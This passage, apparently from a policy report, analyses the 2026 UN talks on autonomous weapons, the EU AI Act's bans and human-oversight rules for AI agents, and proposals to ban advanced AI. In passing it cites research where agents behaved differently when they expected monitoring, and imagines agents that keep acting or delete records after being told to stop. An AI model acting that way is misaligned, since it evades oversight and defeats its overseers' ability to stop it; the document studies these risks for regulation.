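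Russia's position had barely changed by the week of the review conference, when its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to develop restrictions or bans. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), written before the final deal, reports her remarks.

The United States also relies on existing law but was more willing to write down what that law requires. In September 2026, its delegate told the conference's preparatory committee that the expert group should continue "further elaborating and clarifying" how humanitarian law applies, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The United States suggested a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal or technical questions. It also suggested that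 governments voluntarily compare how they apply the law to these weapons. In November, it supported work towards a non-binding instrument, according to EconoTimes.

American opposition to international rules on military AI had hardened by then. In 2025, the United States voted against a separate, broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it objected to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* connects the change in American voting that year with the president's re-election.

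China has joined neither camp. It abstained on the 2023 resolution in committee. In September 2026, it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not say in its short statement whether the rules should be binding.

The argument that existing law is enough combines two claims. The first, that this law already applies to autonomous weapons, is widely accepted, including by Austria and the ICRC, and the Assembly affirms it in resolution 80/57. The second, that existing law gives commanders and developers clear enough answers, is much harder to defend.

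The reactions to the agreed elements are evidence against the second claim. Brazil told the preparatory committee that the final text had diluted the prohibitions and failed to recognise the existing prohibition in humanitarian law on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect the two-tier approach at all. But France thought the report confirmed the approach and contained clear prohibitions, and Spain was pleased that it followed the two-tier structure. Governments that spent three years drafting a text disagree about what it prohibits, so a commander with a few minutes to decide is unlikely to find the underlying law clear.

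The United States answers that governments can clarify the law without a treaty. This is reasonable, and it narrows the disagreement to whether the clarification should be binding. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would create common obligations, strengthen compliance and last longer. A government can drop a non-binding text as soon as it becomes inconvenient, whereas the countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons. But a government that expects to be bound will probably agree to less.

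Russia's argument about errors is also weaker against a two-tier rule than against a total ban. If an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than a human crew, the regulation tier can permit it. Even the ICRC's proposed bans would leave an accurate missile defence lawful.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose a human crew hits the wrong vehicle in 3 attacks out of 100, and an autonomous weapon in 1 out of 100. If the weapon is so cheap and easy to use that an army carries out 500 attacks with it instead of 100, it will hit five wrong vehicles on average, compared with the crew's three. Limits on where and how often an army uses the weapon could prevent this.

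India objected more on security grounds than legal ones. It told the preparatory committee that countries face different threats, and that new rules should not stigmatise emerging technologies or impede legitimate research. A narrow ban would partly meet this concern. But India also wanted the group to keep deliberating long enough to take everyone's worries into account, and treaty supporters wanted above all to avoid prolonged talks.

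### The seven-state proposal and the word "negotiate"

Before the conference, Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore prepared a paper setting out options for the next stage. One option was to continue the existing mandate, which Brazil called unacceptable. Mexico argued that the group had already identified the issues and should start negotiating over them. Panama doubted that another round of the same discussions would be worth the cost, and proposed limiting any such round to five days of meetings.

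Other European governments left more room for compromise. France was willing to accept a negotiating mandate but said it would work with everyone towards one that could win consensus. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining legally and politically binding elements. This combination could fit the two-tier structure quite well. For example, a short protocol could contain the bans, and a political declaration could contain most of the conditions. Switzerland did not say which elements would be legally binding.

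Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference open negotiations on a legally binding instrument. EconoTimes reported that the European Union backed an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open. Supporters of negotiation therefore differed on whether the legal force had to be settled at the start.

The conference began on Monday 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, according to a Euronews report that EconoTimes cites. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, diplomats told Reuters. Procedural disagreements also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were implementing the convention, which disappointed Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief.

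Delegates argued for hours on the last night over a few words, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said afterwards that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so participants agreed on "develop" instead. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak relayed his account from the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Other reports, including CNA's, give the agreed word as "elaborate".

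The word "negotiate" would have given supporters of a treaty a stronger claim that the process was meant to end in one, even though delegates who develop an instrument by consensus will have to bargain over its wording much as negotiators would. A government that accepts "develop" can take part in all the drafting and still maintain that it never agreed to make law.

### What the two-year mandate allows

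The expert group has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Anews, Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument remained possible. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

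The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which let delegates put off the question of legal force. They now have to produce the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, so the two-tier approach remains the starting point.

The main problem is that the same governments will have to agree on the recommendation. If Russia or the United States still opposes a protocol in 2028, it can prevent the group from recommending one. Thöni's description also refers to prohibitions "under international humanitarian law", which a cautious government could interpret as only what that law already prohibits. That interpretation would leave out the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

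Delegates have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding, and this may also affect the text. A government might accept a limit on how long an autonomous weapon can search for targets as good practice but refuse it as a treaty obligation. Supporters of a treaty might then have to choose between strict voluntary rules and weaker binding ones. If delegates settled the legal form early, they would know what they were agreeing to, but they might also lose the consensus that let them agree on the elements.

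Critics regard the two years mainly as a delay. Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Yeni Şafak, complained of a "watered-down mandate" and warned that armed forces are already deploying this technology. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Delay is harmful because a ban becomes harder to accept once armies have bought the weapons and planned around them. But the conference could not reach consensus on the mandate the critics wanted, so the practical alternatives that week were a weaker deal, no deal, or negotiations somewhere else.

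### Staying in the convention or leaving it

Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now say states should be prepared to consider a new process outside the current framework. Stop Killer Robots had already argued in August that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that if some countries do not want to join, the others should go ahead without them. The group counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and thought one year would be enough to negotiate it.

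Supporters of the CCW reply that a treaty needs to include the countries that make the weapons. Singapore told the preparatory committee that many would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but not if it was premature and left out the states with significant capabilities. Russia called discussion in any other forum counterproductive, and India and South Korea warned against dividing the work between several sets of rules.

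Some of the warnings came from countries that want a treaty. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Brazil said the CCW offered the best path to meaningful rules, but that states could not put off that goal indefinitely. The treaty's supporters therefore disagree about the forum among themselves as well as with its opponents.

Earlier treaties show that negotiating outside the CCW can drive away more countries than a few great powers. Egypt voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. At the same meeting, it abstained on the resolutions supporting the landmine and cluster munition treaties, partly because states had developed those treaties outside the UN. India also abstained on the landmine resolution, but said that it follows the CCW's rules on mines, which it believes take account of legitimate defence needs. A forum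 that countries like these accept can subject them to some restrictions even if they reject a ban.

A treaty without the main military powers could still make a difference, as the Ottawa treaty did for landmines. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, it would probably do little at first to restrain the most advanced weapons programmes, but a treaty among 130 countries could do much more to keep autonomous weapons from spreading to smaller armies and police forces.

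Article 8 of the CCW offers a route in between. Any party can formally propose a protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the others for their views. If a majority agree (at least 65 of the 128), the Secretary-General must convene a conference open to every state. Panama suggested in September that the parties explore this option. By August, 66 parties, one more than the minimum, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

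This route may not fully avoid the consensus rule. Under Article 8, states must adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could open the conference, but Russia or the United States might still be able to prevent it from adopting anything. The 66 parties also declared their support before the September cuts to the text, and some might not want to force a conference on the others while the new mandate is running.

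The Assembly could avoid this problem by starting its own negotiations and adopting the result by majority vote. It did something similar with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. In the 2023 committee debate, Cuba complained that states had adopted that treaty prematurely and without consensus. Cuba now wants a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but its complaint shows that a majority vote can leave lasting objections even among countries that favour new law.

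The two-year mandate probably makes an early move to negotiate outside the CCW less likely, because governments that prefer the CCW can now argue for waiting until 2028. The possibility of such a move could still put pressure on a government that blocks a protocol in Geneva, because blocking preserves the status quo only if the others stay. If that government believes they would negotiate elsewhere, it has more reason to accept a text it can help write.

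## The EU AI Act as a ban-and-regulate law for AI

Delegates in Geneva have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but a binding law with a similar structure already exists for AI in general. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations before then.

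The Act covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. It bans a few practices, sets detailed conditions for "high-risk" systems, and requires that people be told they are dealing with AI when they use some others, such as chatbots. It sets hardly any requirements for most other AI systems. The two-tier approach to weapons, by contrast, would set conditions for every autonomous weapon it doesn't ban.

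### Bans on practices

Article 5 originally banned eight practices:

- **Manipulation:** distorting people's behaviour with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm.
- **Exploitation:** distorting behaviour in a similarly harmful way by taking advantage of somebody's age, disability, or social or economic situation.
- **Social scoring:** rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did.
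- **Crime prediction:** predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from a profile or their personality traits.
- **Face scraping:** building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.
- **Emotion inference:** inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **Biometric categorisation:** deducing a person's race, religion, sexual orientation or similar traits from biometric data.
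- **Live biometric identification:** identifying people remotely in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for missing persons.

These rules all restrict how AI is used. Software that infers emotions from a face may not be used in an office, but a company may use the same software for market research if it meets the conditions for high-risk systems. The European Commission, which helps enforce the Act, says the bans cover a very limited set of particularly harmful uses.

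None of the eight bans depends on how autonomous or capable a system is. An agent that nobody can reliably stop is banned only if it does one of the prohibited practices, and even a simple formula could be banned if it is used for social scoring and counts as an AI system.

The ban on manipulation is probably the most relevant to agents, because it covers techniques that distort behaviour, whether that is their objective or only their effect. If a sales agent learned to deceive elderly customers into emptying their savings, its provider could not defend itself just by showing that nobody intended this. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* advises that complying with the bans on manipulation and exploitation may require safeguards in an agent's design.

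### A ban that depends on safeguards

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to add bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

For providers, the companies that put a system on the market, the test has two branches. Let I(x) mean that the provider intends system x to produce such material, F(x) that the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and S(x) that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. The provider may not put x on the market if

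I(x) ∨ (F(x) ∧ ¬S(x))

Suppose a company makes an image generator for advertisers, and testers find a prompt that regularly makes it undress the person in a photo. Selling the generator without a safeguard would be unlawful, although nobody designed it to do this. If the company adds a filter that reliably blocks the prompt and obvious variations on it, the generator becomes lawful, even though the model can still produce the images.

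This comes closer than the original bans to prohibiting a dangerous design, but it still isn't a capability limit. The lawmakers explained that providers should remain free to develop the technical ability to generate images. They said safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but they set no percentage, whereas the 1996 mine rules did. The ban is narrower for people who use a system. They break it only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so an advertiser who uses an unsafe generator for ordinary pictures does not break it.

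Lawmakers could in principle write a rule of the same form for agents that foreseeably act outside their instructions. They would first have to decide which actions to name, which is much harder than naming a prohibited kind of image.

### High-risk systems and human oversight

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

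A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and, for example, does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

"High-risk" does not mean prohibited, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make clear. Providers of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout its life, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation and instructions, and design the system to keep logs. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system, must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

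Article 14 sets out what this oversight requires. Providers must design the system so that people can do the following while it is in use, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong,
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust its output too much,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all,
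- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This resembles the "context-appropriate" human control in the agreed elements on weapons. However, Article 14 is binding and applies to design, whereas the expert group removed references to design from its text.

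Adding a human supervisor doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission's draft guidelines class systems by their intended purpose and treat human oversight as a condition that high-risk systems must meet. This avoids a loophole in China's proposal on weapons, under which a developer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. If an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 100 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand. A supervisor who checks only the final result may be too late to stop actions such as sending emails. They also cite research in which AI agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected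 monitoring but behaved differently otherwise, so even careful supervision may not show how an agent behaves when unmonitored.

They make a similar objection to the accuracy requirement. Accuracy is easy to measure for software that labels images, because each label is right or wrong, but its meaning is much less clear for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

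These are good reasons to doubt that Article 14 will work well for long tasks, but it can still be of some use. A provider could require approval only for steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as sending a rejection letter. If ten of the 200 steps were like this, checking them would take five minutes.

### The compute presumption for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many products. An AI system combines a model, which is the trained software, with an interface and perhaps tools. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model is therefore the provider of the system but not of the model.

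The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). The provider can try to rebut this presumption with evidence about the model.

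A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). For a model with 200 billion parameters:

- **10 trillion tokens:** 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.
- **5 trillion tokens:** 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴, below it.

This is a capability limit that uses training compute as a proxy, but crossing the threshold only gives the provider more duties. Providers may still sell the model, but they must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under some proposals for advanced AI, crossing a compute threshold would instead trigger a ban.

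Training compute is easy to count before a model is released, but it is a poor measure of what an agent can do. Giving a model access to a web browser and a command line doesn't change the compute used to train it, though it may make the model much more dangerous. The Act partly accounts for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. In its advice on agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

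A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It requires them to always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They should test models with tools and in agents, not only with single questions. A provider that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict or delay the model's release until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

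The Code therefore contains something like a ban on models that are too hard to control. However, providers largely set the level of acceptable risk themselves, and they can choose to comply with the Act in another way. The lawmakers also explained in the Omnibus that following such codes does not create a presumption that the provider has complied with the Act, contrary to what Gardhouse and colleagues write about the Code.

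### How the rules apply to AI agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they are covered "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the Commission's answer to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had left doubt about whether agents always count as AI systems. On its advice page, the Commission says more clearly that it considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, but it calls its views "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) maps the other EU laws that providers of agents must also comply with, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

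It is harder to tell whether a general agent is high-risk, because the classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class simply by describing the agent's purpose narrowly.

In May 2026, the European Commission answered much of this question in the draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. A line in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude a use if the advertising promotes it. The Commission also assesses linked agents as a whole, so a provider can't avoid the duties by splitting a high-risk task among modules that look harmless on their own.

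This makes the use rule work a little like a capability limit. A provider whose agent can do many things must either meet the high-risk duties or rule out the listed uses clearly and consistently. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

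### An agent that books travel, screens job applicants and writes code

Suppose a company sells an office agent built on a model above the compute threshold. A small firm uses it to book flights and hotels, score job applications and write code for the firm's website. In 1 of every 50 long tasks in testing, the agent kept working after a user told it to stop.

The table treats each use as if the company sold it separately. It shows the duties that will apply once all the Act's rules take effect.

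| Part of the agent | Class | Main duties | Rule on failing to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking travel | Not high-risk | Tell people, such as hotel staff, that they are dealing with AI | None |
| Screening applicants | High-risk | Risk management, logs, accuracy and human oversight | Article 14 |
| Writing code | Usually not high-risk | Few | None |
| Underlying model | Systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | General duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |

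Scoring applications is high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice, because the scores influence who gets an interview. In the draft guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks the top five candidates for a recruiter who can override it. An agent that only converted CVs to a standard file format could be exempt. The firm would probably break the ban on emotion inference at work if it also asked the agent to judge applicants' emotions from video interviews.

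The Act does not ban the agent for being hard to control. If the agent is used for hiring, its failure to stop when told to would probably breach Article 14, and the company would have to fix it before selling the agent for that purpose. The same failure breaks no specific rule in the Act when the agent is used to book travel, even if it keeps reserving hotels after its user has told it to stop.

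This makes some sense, because job applicants usually don't choose the software that judges them and may never learn why they were rejected, whereas the firm chose the travel agent and pays for the extra hotels it books. The argument is weaker for coding agents. One with access to the firm's servers might delete customer records after somebody tells it to stop, which could do more damage than a bad score on one application. Yet the Act requires a stop button only for the hiring tool.

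If the company advertises one agent for all office work, the whole product would count as high-risk under the draft guidelines. It would need to meet Article 14 even for customers who only use it to book flights. The company could avoid this by consistently excluding hiring in its advertising, contracts and instructions. A customer that used the agent for hiring anyway would be changing its intended purpose and would take on the provider's duties. A small firm could find those duties very hard to meet without the company's help.

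Authorities can also act against individual models and systems. The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. National authorities can order similar steps for an AI system that presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights. The company could therefore lose the right to sell its agent because of how it behaves, but only after an authority has investigated that agent, whereas a ban in Article 5 would apply from the start.

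### Dates and enforcement after the 2026 Omnibus

The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed. These are the main dates now in force:

- **2 February 2025:** the original bans apply.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for general-purpose models begin.
- **2 August 2026:** transparency rules begin, and the Commission's AI Office starts enforcement alongside national authorities.
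- **2 December 2026:** the two new bans begin.
- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law.

Until December 2027, Article 14 will not apply to the firm's scoring of applicants, though discrimination and data protection laws already do. High-risk systems on the market before then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents may not stay exempt for long, since a provider that replaces the underlying model every few months will probably make such a change.

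There is little evidence yet of how well the bans work. Authorities could enforce them from August 2025, but none had announced any action under them about a year after the bans first took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The forum also found that responsibility for the bans was split among many authorities, and some countries assigned different bans to different authorities. The lack of action could mean that companies were obeying the bans or that authorities were not ready to look for violations.

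The AI Office began its part of the enforcement on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the next day. Under the Omnibus, it generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. If such a company provided the office agent, the AI Office would supervise that company, while a national authority would supervise the small firm that uses the agent for hiring.

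A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations, the limit is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines would be €140 million and €60 million.

### Military and security uses outside both sets of rules

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a government or a private company. According to Recital 24, this is because EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and because public international law is a more suitable framework for military uses of AI, including lethal force.

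The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A provider that sells the same agent to armies and travel agencies must still follow the Act for the civilian product. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

The weapons talks reach some of the excluded uses, but the agreed elements deal only with autonomous weapons in armed conflict. Several government uses of AI agents therefore fall outside both:

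- **Intelligence analysis:** an agent reads intercepted messages and compiles lists of people to watch.
- **Peacetime hacking:** an intelligence service's agent breaks into foreign computer networks.
- **Target recommendations:** an agent suggests targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack and with what weapon.
- **Military administration:** an agent orders fuel, schedules repairs or rewrites software on a defence network.

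Other laws still apply to many of these uses. For example, humanitarian law governs the officer's attack, and national law may restrict surveillance. But neither the Act nor the agreed elements requires anyone to be able to stop these agents. The hacking agent is perhaps the most worrying, since it may run for weeks on networks its operators cannot fully see. In an armed conflict, a state might accept that such an agent is a weapon, but the definition in the agreed elements fits missiles and drones much better than software that copies files.

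The Act does cover police use of AI, but the law enforcement uses listed in Annex III are matters such as judging evidence or predicting whether somebody will reoffend. An armed police robot that chose its own targets isn't on that list, so it might not be high-risk under the Act. The agreed elements don't cover ordinary policing either, though human rights law would restrict the robot's use of force.

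National security is also hard to distinguish from public security in practice, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. An agent that searches social media for terrorist plots might have to meet the Act's conditions if the police run it, but not if an intelligence service does. Governments could therefore have a reason to give such work to their intelligence services.

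## Proposals to ban some advanced AI systems and regulate the rest

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations has extra duties but may still sell it. Four proposals from 2025 would ban some advanced AI instead.

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on a list of prohibited uses and behaviours. The longer gate-closure plan is named after the idea of closing the gates to human-level and superhuman general AI. The fourth proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the governance team of the Machine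 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Conditions on the rest | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence, until it is safe and the public wants it | None | Not specified |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours that governments would choose | Licences and audits for advanced systems | National regulators, with an international body to check compliance |
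| Gate-closure plan | Models above 10²⁷ operations in total, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Duties that rise with autonomy, generality and intelligence | National agencies at first, then an international one |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴ | A coalition led by the United States and China |

### Comparisons with the weapons talks

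The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives example red lines for both autonomous weapons and general AI. One would prohibit weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". Campaigners wanted that standard in Geneva, but the expert group's drafts used "context-appropriate" control instead. Other examples concern AI systems that copy themselves or that nobody can shut down.

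The organisers also cite the Mine Ban Treaty as evidence that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can create binding rules without the largest military powers. This precedent fits some red lines better than others. A country that gives up mines makes its own land safer, whatever other countries do, but a group of countries that agreed not to build self-replicating AI would get much less protection if American and Chinese companies kept building it, because software crosses borders easily.

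Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

However, some smaller countries have leverage over AI that they never had over mines. Almost any army can make a mine, but a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A coalition that included the Netherlands could slow AI development even in countries that refused to join, though those countries would presumably put heavy pressure on the coalition not to do so.

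The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum on which rival states can agree. The weapons talks give some reason for caution. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would restrict governments little because it would apply only to weapons that meet five criteria at once. Governments might also agree quickly on an AI red line if it prohibited only systems that nobody planned to build.

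Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, signed the call and has also criticised the weapons talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes him complaining that states had decided it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue". He was speaking only about weapons, but the red lines campaign also needs governments to move from discussion to agreement.

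### Red lines for uses and behaviours

The call's organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They don't endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples of prohibited uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. Their examples of prohibited behaviours are closer to capability limits:

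- **Self-replication:** developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.
- **No termination:** developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful human control over them.
- **Weapons of mass destruction:** deploying systems that help people develop such weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** releasing, without controls, agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

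The first two red lines resemble China's criteria of self-evolution and impossibility of termination, but each red line would apply on its own. The red line on termination would ban an agent that nobody could shut down, even if it was otherwise harmless.

Of these examples, the termination line comes closest to a ban on uncontrollable AI, but it doesn't specify who must be able to shut the system down. Suppose a company publishes a model for anyone to download, and 10,000 people run copies that they can each switch off but the company can't. If the rule requires only that somebody can stop each copy, it would allow this model, but if the developer must be able to stop them all, it would ban nearly every downloadable model, however weak.

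The word "capable" is a problem in the self-replication line, as it is in the definition of an autonomous weapon. An agent that can run ordinary commands can copy files, including its own model file if it has access to it. Its ability to replicate itself may therefore depend more on the security of the company's servers than on the model.

The call does not set out a detailed regulation tier, but its organisers expect national regulators to license advanced systems and require safety audits. They suggest an international body to check compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

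### The red lines deadline at the end of 2026

The call asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with the red lines in operation and robustly enforced. By that summer, more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations had signed it. But the organisers themselves proposed a less ambitious step for the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by a group of ministers launching them.

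Governments do not seem to have reached an agreement by late November. Secretary-General Guterres was then asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within the next year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

The United States is an obstacle. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios later warned at the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security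 Council* (2026).

Governments are divided even about discussing non-military AI at the UN. A draft resolution would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together for such discussions. It passed a committee vote on 25 November by only 79 votes to 57, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The two votes aren't directly comparable, since the AI dispute concerned the UN's role. A government could oppose that draft and still support strict limits on AI. The European Union, which objected to the draft, already bans some AI practices.

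French President Emmanuel Macron has obtained voluntary promises instead. In November he brought together about fifty leaders from governments, companies, research laboratories and international organisations. They agreed to improve independent evaluation of the most advanced models, share warnings of serious incidents and make developers take more responsibility, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

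Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French Center for AI Safety, which runs the red lines campaign with The Future Society, said the text lacked effective enforcement. The companies' promise is close to what the termination red line would require, except that under the red line, a company whose shutdown mechanism didn't work would be breaking the law.

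### A ban on superintelligence without a regulation tier

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 consists almost entirely of a proposed ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably and strong public support for building it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the statement is one of many such appeals.

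This ban's conditions make it different from bans on weapons. The statement's supporters could accept superintelligence if its developers solved the problem of control, whereas the governments that banned blinding lasers didn't intend to allow them once engineers had improved them.

The statement has no regulation tier, so it doesn't cover an agent that is already hard to control but falls short of superintelligence. This keeps the demand simple and leaves useful AI unrestricted. It also means a company could work towards a banned system without meeting any conditions until it was about to build one.

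Nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent until it is built, and by then it may be too late to enforce a ban. A short public statement can leave this problem to later negotiators, but a treaty needs a test that inspectors can apply before the system is built. The gate-closure plan and the MIRI draft both base that test on the amount of computation.

### The gate-closure plan

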